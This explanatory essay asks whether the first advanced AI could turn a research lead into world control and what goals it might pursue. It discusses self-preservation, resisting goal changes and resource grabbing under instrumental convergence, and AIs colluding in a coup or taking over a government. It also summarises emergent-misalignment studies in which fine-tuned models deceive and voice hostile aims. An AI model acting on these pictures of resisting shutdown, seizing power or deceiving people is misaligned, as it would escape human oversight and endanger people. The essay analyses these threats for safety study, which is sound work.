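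How well the *AI 2027* scenario has done depends on which prediction is checked. It predicted that AI would speed up algorithmic progress to 1.5 times its normal pace in early 2026, and thezvi judges that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose because METR measured overall model improvement, which includes the effect of more computing power. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would complete 11-hour coding tasks with 80 per cent success by July 2026. Naam compares that with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes for research tasks and finds actual performance 44 times lower, but those tasks are harder to specify than the ones in the forecast.

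Researchers on *AI 2040*, a related project, still expect roughly the future that *AI 2027* describes, and believe that events have followed it more closely than they had predicted. The scenario's hardest prediction, which requires research to reach fifty times its normal pace by September 2027, is still untested. A company that has just doubled its pace would still need to speed up another twenty-five-fold.

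### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would take place inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. If a team with twice the labour and the same computing power made nearly twice as much progress, the need to run experiments would not be slowing research much. Since human researchers are expensive, the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, although their guesses might be no better than the staff surveys.

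A similar trial could measure the gain per ECI point directly. Half the teams would keep the old model when a new one came out, and the difference between the two groups' results after some months would replace the self-reported 4X. Companies would have to judge the teams by discoveries that improve real models rather than by the amount of code written or tasks finished.

Spending records would resolve the question that separates Naam's estimate from the higher one. Without revealing any discoveries, a company could publish what shares of its research budget go to people, experiments and running AI, and how much computing power it used for each new model. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such reports and to place auditors inside the leading companies. These auditors could also see what the companies won't publish.

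The pace of improvement over the next year will help show whether the loop sustains itself. If Anthropic's models keep improving about twice as fast as before while its staff and computing power grow at their usual rates, the loop is probably amplifying human research without sustaining itself. If the pace rises to three and then four times the old rate with no matching rise in those inputs, the loop has probably passed 1 and become self-sustaining. Evaluators would need to include unreleased models, which supplied much of the evidence this time, and tests of work that computers can't easily check, because a narrow acceleration would not show up there.

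## Whether the first system could turn a lead into control

A company that doubles the pace of its AI research may still be only a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the importance of such a gap depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

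### How long leads usually last

Bostrom estimated the typical gap between rival projects from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower country was about four years behind with the atomic bomb, three with the hydrogen bomb and five with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. It was four months behind with satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month behind with human spaceflight. If a takeoff lasted only days, even a one-month lead would probably produce a single winner.

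Six races between two governments are a small sample, and AI may resemble mathematics more than rocketry, because a new idea doesn't always require a new factory. Bostrom gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas by the early 1970s, which gave them a secret lead of several years over the academics who independently published the same ideas in the late 1970s.

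A lead can also be decisive when two takeoffs overlap. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later and moves at the same pace, the leader becomes superintelligent three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

### Six months ahead

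If AI capability doubles every seven months, a project six months ahead is about 1.8 times (2^(6/7)) as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times (2^6) as capable. Ord counts this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

Both figures assume that the rival follows the same path six months later, without copying the leader or being sabotaged by it. Copying would shorten the gap, and sabotage would lengthen it.

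Having 64 times the capability does not make the leader 64 times as powerful. Suppose the leader has 64 times as many equally clever AI researchers. If they get in one another's way as much as in the earlier example with λ = 0.75, they do only about 23 times as much research. The leader also has no more soldiers, power stations or factories than before.

Christiano doubts that a small group could ever get far enough ahead. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of her notes on Bostrom's book, he estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. By that standard, a 64-fold lead is far too small. But the required gain depends on the starting size. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold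 gain to match the billion-dollar team after its 10,000-fold gain.

One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could concentrate on defeating armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal on that scale.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still leave one project able to take over the world. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, he claimed, a 30-year lead in technology was enough to defeat everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100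 times that speed, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years. Technology projects often have leads that long, so he put the chance of a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. Then the whole field speeds up tenfold, mostly through published work that both projects can use. If the leader's private stock doubles to 200 ideas but the rival gains 1,000 a year, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks.

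Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. If both projects kept all their discoveries secret, the time between them would stay the same. He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first.

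The correction is convincing, and it means the share of progress made in private matters more than the length of the initial lead. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He imagines such a company, already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it.

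A reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas after all. In the example above, that lead doubled while the lead in time shrank from a year to ten weeks. Extra ideas could be decisive in hacking, where an attacker can use a new method the same day, but ten weeks is very little time to manufacture a new weapon and win a war with it.

### Leaks, theft and rented intelligence

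A rival can learn some of what the leader knows by reading published papers, hiring people who worked on the leading system, or paying to use that system and training its own model on the answers. Even without the details, it knows which approach succeeded. Hoffman points out that research into methods already known to work may go faster than the leader's search through unknown ones.

Theft could close the gap much faster. A trained model is a file, so a thief with enough suitable computers could run a copy soon after stealing it. One reader of Grace's notes asked why a government with access to the leader's code would need months to catch up, as Bostrom suggests. Another answered that the government might be slow to accept that its own technology had lost, and that the code might be written for different computers.

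If a thief copies the leader's system and has as much computing power as the leader, the theft limits the lead to roughly the time since the copy was made. A leader who wants to stay a year ahead therefore has to prevent every such theft for a year. If the thief has only a tenth of the computing power, it can run only a tenth as many copies, and it may soon fall behind again.

Espionage doesn't always work that quickly. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, partly because the Soviet Union had to build an industry to make it. Bostrom expects an AI project to leak less once AI does most of the work, since there would be fewer disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

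### How close the leading models are

At present no company keeps the public lead for long. By Epoch AI's count, the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. Many of these changes were tiny. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, their scores differed by less than 0.3 points, and each score had an uncertainty range about ten points wide.

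Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. Between January and May 2026, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's collection of studies, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of three months. It also includes two larger estimates from 2026, of about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly in September and six to seven months for hacking in October. These studies used different tests, so they don't show that the overall gap is growing.

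Open models may be further behind closed ones than the usual figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public benchmarks, though some private testers may have used services that ran the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

The usual method also measures a gap only after the followers have closed it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that scored 51 on another index in June. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 counts as 3.4 months behind. But the best closed model had by then reached 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match it. If the leaders have just sped up, this measure won't show it until the followers reach the leaders' current scores.

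All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. METR relied partly on such models when it found, in its review of Anthropic, that the company's pace had nearly doubled. A company that keeps its best system for internal use gives rivals no answers to train on and little evidence of which methods worked. The leader on public tests could keep changing every seven weeks while one company's internal models moved a year ahead.

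Companies release their models because customers pay for them and would otherwise go to a competitor. A RAND report describes how a company or country could also build a lasting lead this way. Better AI brings wider use, which brings money to reinvest in better AI, until the leader has what the report calls a decisive economic advantage. A company could sell AI and still protect its research lead, either by selling last year's model and using this year's for research, or by renting out its newest model but blocking customers from using it to develop AI. A company has more reason to keep its best system to itself if it expects to gain a lot from winning the research race.

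### Factories, experiments and armed states

Bostrom lists six skills that could make a superintelligence powerful: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. He argues that its power lies in its intelligence and that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough to start building whatever it needed. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets this help by ordering proteins by email.

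Hacking and persuasion could give the first system power very quickly, because the computers and people it would use already exist. New technology is slower, since even an excellent design needs materials, energy and testing. Attempting a takeover with a weapon tested only in simulation would be dangerous. A superintelligence would probably need fewer experiments than human engineers do, but Bostrom gives no reason to think that it would need almost none.

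Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a short time. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost decisively to a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

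But the coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles, and it spent months moving them to the region. Suppose two AI projects are six months apart and each needs two years to manufacture a new weapon after designing it. The leader has the weapon first, but only for six months, no matter how much more advanced its research is. It would have to win within those six months or use them to stop its rival's factory from opening. Robots that built factories faster would shorten the two years, but the rival might soon have similar robots.

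Hoffman treats conquest as worthwhile only if the captured resources are worth more than the effort of taking them. Other agents can make it less worthwhile by agreeing to punish any attacker or by designing their hardware to become useless if seized. A weaker AI that has prepared for conflict might defeat a stronger one that has put all its effort into research and trade. However, an AI can copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their previous owner did, while a human conqueror can't take over the skills of the people he kills.

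Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A government that had them could retaliate against a leader with far better technology, so the leader would have to disable those weapons or persuade the government not to use them. Bostrom imagines a lead so large that one country could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and we can't infer the answer from a ratio of 64 to 1 in research.

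### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep that advantage.

The American government tried a gentler plan in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its monopoly on atomic weapons and let an international agency control uranium mining and nuclear technology. Members of the United Nations Security Council could not have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

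We can't tell whether a first strike would have worked. One reader of Grace's notes thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then replenished its arsenal while the Soviet Union was still recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would also have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

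The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before any other country did. If even that lead was not enough to dominate the world, this is strong evidence that a technological lead doesn't easily become control. If the United States could have dominated the world but chose not to, the example is much less reassuring about AI, because an AI might choose differently.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a lead might not use it to take control. A government that already has a great deal gains less from having more, and it may refuse to do certain things whatever the reward. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25. A unified AI that always wanted more resources would have none of these reasons, though it would still have to consider that it might fail.

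An AI company would also start from a much weaker position than the United States did in 1945. Grace notes that the country was a large part of the world and that no small group within it could easily have used the bomb to take over. A company that tried to use a similar advantage would first have to deal with its own government.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best historical evidence on the other side. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions after arriving with a few hundred men. Technology alone doesn't explain their success, which also depended heavily on epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end. But the Aztecs and Incas had never met an enemy like the Spanish, whereas governments now have years of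 warning about powerful AI. Whether they prepare may matter as much as the size of the leader's advantage.

### Sabotage and deterrence

A rival that expects to lose could sabotage the leader's work. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq to stop the country from developing a bomb, and a government could attack a data centre for similar reasons. It could also hack the computers inside and spoil months of training.

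*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a 2025 paper that proposes using this threat as a deterrent. MAIM stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", a phrase modelled on the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If every major power knows that its rivals would disable any project that came close to giving it dominance, none has much to gain by starting one. The paper warns that AI could provide "superweapons", such as advanced drone swarms or decisive cyber weapons.

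A country can carry out sabotage without the best AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A guarded data centre is a much harder target than an out-of-date browser, but the result shows that a model half a year behind the leaders in hacking can still be dangerous.

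Deterrence may be harder to maintain with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a missile launch is easy to detect but an outsider might not notice that a laboratory's research had begun to accelerate. There is also no obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes an attempt to dominate. If capability doubles every month and a government takes three months to decide whether to attack, the system will be eight times as capable by the time it decides. By then the system may be helping to defend its own data centres, or its owners may have spread it over many sites.

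Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. They want governments to clarify in advance how deterrence would apply to an intelligence explosion, so that nobody escalates by mistake.

A leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising to share the benefits, but they might not believe it. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. A promise to share superintelligence would be even harder to believe, because the leader might soon be strong enough to break it without consequences. Inspectors inside the leading data centres would help more than promises, if rival governments could agree to admit them.

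### When many copies count as one system

A company may run millions of copies of its best model, but they might not act together. Grace points out that an AI's copies could together be more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because they would be working for different people. Two companies might use the same model to negotiate against each other, with each copy trying to get the better deal for its own side. If the model were used this way all over the world, the same people would still be in charge.

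Hoffman, by contrast, assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate so well that we can treat them as one. The two views are compatible, because identical copies may or may not share goals. If each copy wants to serve its own user, their goals conflict even though their software is identical. If training has given them all the same aim for the world as a whole, they want the same outcome. They might hardly need to communicate, since each could work out what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place.

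In the second case, a lead in time matters less than how widely people use the model. A model that ran most of the world's companies and armed forces could take control even if a rival's model were just as capable. Selling AI to many customers normally spreads power, but here it would put a single agent inside all of their organizations. Developers could reduce this danger by relying on several models with different training, so that a bad aim in one would be less likely to appear in the others.

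Different models could still join forces. Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems deciding together to launch a coup and create an order in which they, rather than people, make the decisions. Hoffman describes how such partners might settle their differences without the losses of a fight. If the weaker AI controls 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one could agree to devote up to 30 per cent to the weaker one's goals. They would need some way to make the agreement binding, perhaps by modifying themselves so that each wanted to keep it.

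Without such a guarantee, a coalition of AIs would have the same problem as Bostrom's human conspirators, because any member might expect the others to turn on it later. People could exploit this distrust by rewarding an AI that exposed the plan. Copies of one model with a shared aim would be much harder to divide.

A successful coalition would have defeated every human rival, but it would hardly count as "the first system" in the bold claim's sense. Its members would decide the future by bargaining with each other, and a model that arrived a year after the first could get a large share of the outcome.

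## Whether the outcome would be malicious, banal or valuable

A system or coalition that won control would shape the future according to what it wanted. Most people who fear the first AGI expect it to be indifferent, rather than to have the human motives that films tend to give rebellious machines, such as resentment of their makers. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines an AI that controls a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, without ever weighing their lives against journey times, because it has no notion that running people over is bad.

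Yudkowsky thinks hatred has causes in people that an AI would lack. A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and wants to punch back. Evolution favoured this reflex because people are less likely to attack someone who retaliates. A young AI would have no such reflex, and might first think of standing somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the punch was deliberate, that the attacker was an opponent, and that hitting back could change how other people behaved. Even then, it might decide that punching someone in front of a crowd wasn't worth the trouble.

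### Clever minds with pointless goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, an AI could be far better than people at science and strategy and want only to calculate more decimal places of pi. The thesis is a response to the common objection that a mind clever enough to run the world would want something better than smooth traffic.

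Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A planner with that skill could rank its plans by how many digits of pi they produce as easily as by how many lives they save. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether it is, but he notes that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there may be moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, but a system could lack whatever it takes to grasp them and still plan better than everyone else.

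The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised agents that nobody could run in practice and as physically possible machines.

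Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. If it is true, we can't assume that a superintelligence would have a good goal just because it is intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a bad goal is likely. How likely a bad goal is depends on how people build the system. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That was reasonable when programmers expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now start with a model trained on a large share of what people have written, so it is less obvious which would be easier to build.

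### What most goals have in common

A goal as harmless as calculating pi could still be dangerous. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

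An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would produce fewer of them if people switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both. It could produce more by turning more matter into computers. People would be relevant to its goal mainly as a possible threat and as raw material. It might cooperate with them for years, but if it ever expected that destroying them would yield more digits, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

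Modest goals don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be certain it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check, and then to check the checks. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but if testing had no downside and the AI had no better use for its time, it would continue. An AI that cared only about one planet might likewise take resources from other planets to defend it.

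Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might deliberately change its final goals, for example to convince a partner that it would keep a promise. It might not want more intelligence if it could get good advice from others. He compares this to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. If an agent had powerful competitors, they might already have taken the resources it wanted, or taking more might start a fight.

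The case for unlimited expansion is therefore strongest for a system that has already won, since it has no rivals. In a shared takeoff, an AI with the same goal might do better by trading. The argument also applies much less to Drexler's services, which have no reason to keep running once a job is done. But companies are now paying for systems that carry out long projects on their own, and a system with a year's work to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off before the work is done.

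### What the paperclips were meant to show

The standard example of a banal outcome is an AI that turns the world into paperclips. In Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it ends up trying to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then increasing amounts of space into paperclip factories.

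According to the wiki entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky, who first mentioned the idea on a mailing list, imagined that people would give an AI one goal but its internal processes would settle on another that looked completely arbitrary to them. The paperclips were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy that goal. Many readers instead took the lesson to be that people should be careful what they ask for. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now calls the shapes "squiggles" and describes the thought experiment as showing how an AI could destroy humanity even if its makers were competent and meant no harm.

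The two versions call for different precautions. If the problem is a bad instruction, a better one might solve it, such as "make a thousand paperclips and then stop". If the problem is that training produces goals nobody intended, even perfect instructions may not help. Human evolution is an example of the second problem. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and one result is that people get bored by repetition, whether or not variety helps them have children. Someone who knew only that evolution selected for reproduction could hardly have predicted this.

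We can't infer from either version how likely such a failure is. The paperclip example effectively refutes the idea that an AI would have to be hostile to be catastrophic. It is less useful for predicting the goals a real system would have, because making paperclips is about as far from human concerns as a goal can get. Developers who train a system to be helpful might get something much closer to what they intended.

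### Nearly right may not be enough

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Human value has many parts, he argues, and losing just one can be enough to make the rest worthless, so even a close approximation to human values could go very badly.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A second mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not their connection to anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything except experience itself, and would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last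 mind is possible, because he finds consciousness confusing.

Whether one missing part would ruin a future depends on how the parts combine. If the future's value were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would remove a tenth of the total. If it were the product of the ten, losing one would reduce the total to zero. But even then, a mind that got every part 90 per cent right would keep about 35 per cent of the value (0.9^10), so an imprecise copy of human values would be much better than one with a part missing.

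Yudkowsky claims that more than one of these losses would be fatal, though not that every one would be. Consciousness is his most convincing case, since it is hard to see what would be good about a universe in which nobody felt anything. Boredom is less convincing, because some people would think a wonderful experience repeated a billion times was worth a great deal, even if they would have preferred more variety.

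### Would other people's values pass the test?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, asks what happens if we apply the fragility argument to people. He first looks for a general reason to believe the argument, noting that Grace has described Yudkowsky's examples as rather particular ways of differing slightly from human values. Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed more broadly that if someone began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall quickly.

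For Carlsmith, the closest thing to a formal argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Pursuing two different goals can lead to similar results in ordinary situations but completely different ones at the extremes. Suppose an AI judges how happy people are by how much they laugh. This works fairly well over a normal week, but a very powerful AI would search through every possible arrangement of matter for the one with the most laughter, which might be a machine that plays recordings of it.

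But this argument also applies to humans. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant experiences that had no connection to reality. Their ideal future would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. Similarly, utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree on most everyday choices with those who want as little suffering as possible, but given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco. The Red and Green Lines both run from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs.

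If small differences in values are always disastrous, nobody can safely trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might change after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and uses its absurdity to question the premises. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips. Someone could avoid the conclusion by claiming that people would agree if they thought for long enough, but he points out that this convenient assumption still needs evidence.

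His argument is a serious problem for the broad version of fragility. If one person's idea of a good future would be worth a lot to other people despite their differences, then some imperfect copies of human values are good enough, and an AI might have one of them. If it would be worth almost nothing to them, then keeping AI under the control of a few people is much less reassuring than it sounds. Yudkowsky can still reply that people share brains, bodies and a history, so their values may be similar enough to each other while an AI's are not. That is plausible, but fragility then depends on how large the difference is, which nobody has measured.

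A ruler with different values might also leave room for other people's, so the fragility of value is most threatening when a single goal claims all the resources. Many human wants are limited, and someone who wants a home, friends and interesting work doesn't need a galaxy. If the ruler of a billion galaxies let others use 1 per cent of them as they liked, those people would have ten million. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2003 that even a tiny share of what a superintelligence could provide would be enough for a very long and very good life.

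### Is curiosity useful to everyone?

Some critics think a superintelligence would keep at least some of what people value, such as curiosity, because it would need it to achieve its goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would have to learn about metals, physics and any rivals it might meet. If curiosity is useful for almost every goal, even a paperclip maximiser might fill the universe with exploration and discovery.

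*Value is Fragile* replies that exploration is useful only up to a point. Anyone with a goal has to divide their time between looking for better methods and using the best one they have found. Suppose an AI tests designs for paperclip factories in random order. The thousandth design has a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far, and the millionth has one in a million. On average, only about 14 of the first million designs would be the best yet when the AI tried them. The AI would soon make more paperclips if it stopped searching and kept building the best factory it had found. But people want a steady supply of new things even when the old ones are better.

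Bostrom's paper supports this reply. Information has no practical value to an agent if it would never affect its decisions, and he sees no general reason to expect an agent to pursue knowledge it can't use. The critics are right that the early part of such a future could contain an enormous amount of science, particularly if the AI had rivals who kept inventing new weapons. But this science would stop once further research was no longer worth the resources it used. On most views, it would also have little value if no conscious being did it or benefited from it.

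### Lives unlike ours

Another objection is that the fragility thesis is a form of prejudice. A civilisation of AIs might have goals that mean nothing to us and still find great value in its own existence. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings who enjoy pleasures he can't imagine, and that this is what the future looks like "if things go right". But he argues that the wish for a rich variety of minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't share. If nothing powerful wants such a galaxy, there is no reason to expect one.

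This reply is a good objection to the idea that any goal at all would lead to something wonderful, but it doesn't show that human morality is the only source of worthwhile lives. Suppose people died out and octopuses later evolved into a species with language and cities. Their art might bore us and their customs might disgust us, but many people would still think their friendships and pleasures made the universe better than an empty one, even if they had inherited nothing from human morality. That judgment depends on whether the octopuses have lives that can go well or badly for them, which is a separate question from whether they want what we want.

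Animals have feelings such as pleasure and pain because feelings helped their ancestors survive, and evolution might produce something similar on another planet. An AI needn't have developed that way, and nobody knows whether one that ran the world would feel anything. A population of conscious AIs that cared about each other could be worth a great deal, while a single unconscious system might be worth no more than the paperclips, even if it spoke eloquently about love and beauty. We can't tell whether a system that learned to write from human books is conscious just by talking to it, because it could produce the same sentences either way.

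Some people see an important difference between two futures in which humans have lost control. In one, our successors learn from human culture, change it and go on living in ways we might admire. In the other, machines make copies of a pointless object. The first wouldn't be banal, but humans wouldn't have directed it, because they neither chose nor endorsed it. It would also be a terrible injustice if the successors killed or dispossessed people to get there. Bostrom describes a less obvious danger, a "false utopia" that people would approve of today but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. Everyone who voted for such a future might be satisfied at first but disappointed after a few centuries.

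### Cruel orders and credible threats

Most of these writers may expect indifference, but the outcome could also be malicious, most simply if cruel people gave the AI its orders. Orthogonality implies that a superintelligence could serve a tyrant as well as a saint, and Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build one to serve only themselves or whoever paid for it. Human tyrants need soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to carry out an atrocity. An AI that always obeyed would remove that protection. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably reduces the danger of a banal outcome, but it could increase the danger of a malicious one unless someone also decides which instructions the system should refuse.

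Threats between AI systems could also lead to cruelty. Suppose one AI cares about people and another cares only about paperclips. The second has no interest in hurting anyone, but it knows that the first would give up resources to prevent suffering, so it could threaten to cause some. To make the threat believable, it might alter its own goals, like Bostrom's promise-keeping agent, and let others inspect the change. If the first AI refused to give up the resources, the second would carry out its threat even though it no longer gained anything by doing so.

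The first AI could protect itself by making it equally clear that it never gives in. A sensible opponent would then have no reason to threaten it. But two systems might commit themselves at the same time, or one might misjudge the other. This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can say how often such threats would succeed. It does suggest a danger specific to a shared takeoff. A single paperclip maximiser would have no rivals to threaten, so it wouldn't have this reason to make anyone suffer.

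### A hostile character from bad code

Training could also make an AI malicious by accident. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers took finished language models and trained them further on a narrow set of examples, in which the answers contained insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile or otherwise misaligned preferences in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

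In the controls, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as having a harmless educational purpose. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. A plausible interpretation is that the model learned something about the kind of character who would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

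*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports the effect in roughly 20 per cent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50 per cent from the newer GPT-4.1. Other researchers have since found it in many other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series, on eight of Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored 30 answers to each question for alignment. Training on insecure code lowered the scores in all four families.

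Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers given by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to about 41 per cent. Its score on a separate honesty test fell by much less, from 56 to 46 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage is broad but varies from question to question. The type of training also seems to affect the type of misbehaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

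Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* reports, is that "be generally bad" is an easier and more stable solution for training to find than "write insecure code but otherwise be good". If so, a company could give a model a hostile character without including any hostile examples in its training data.

Further training can largely hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled the original coding examples. Other methods are applied during the harmful training itself. *Transplanting, inverting,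 and preventing a misalignment persona* cites one that reduced the effect about tenfold in an open coding model by blocking some of the internal features that the training would otherwise have used.

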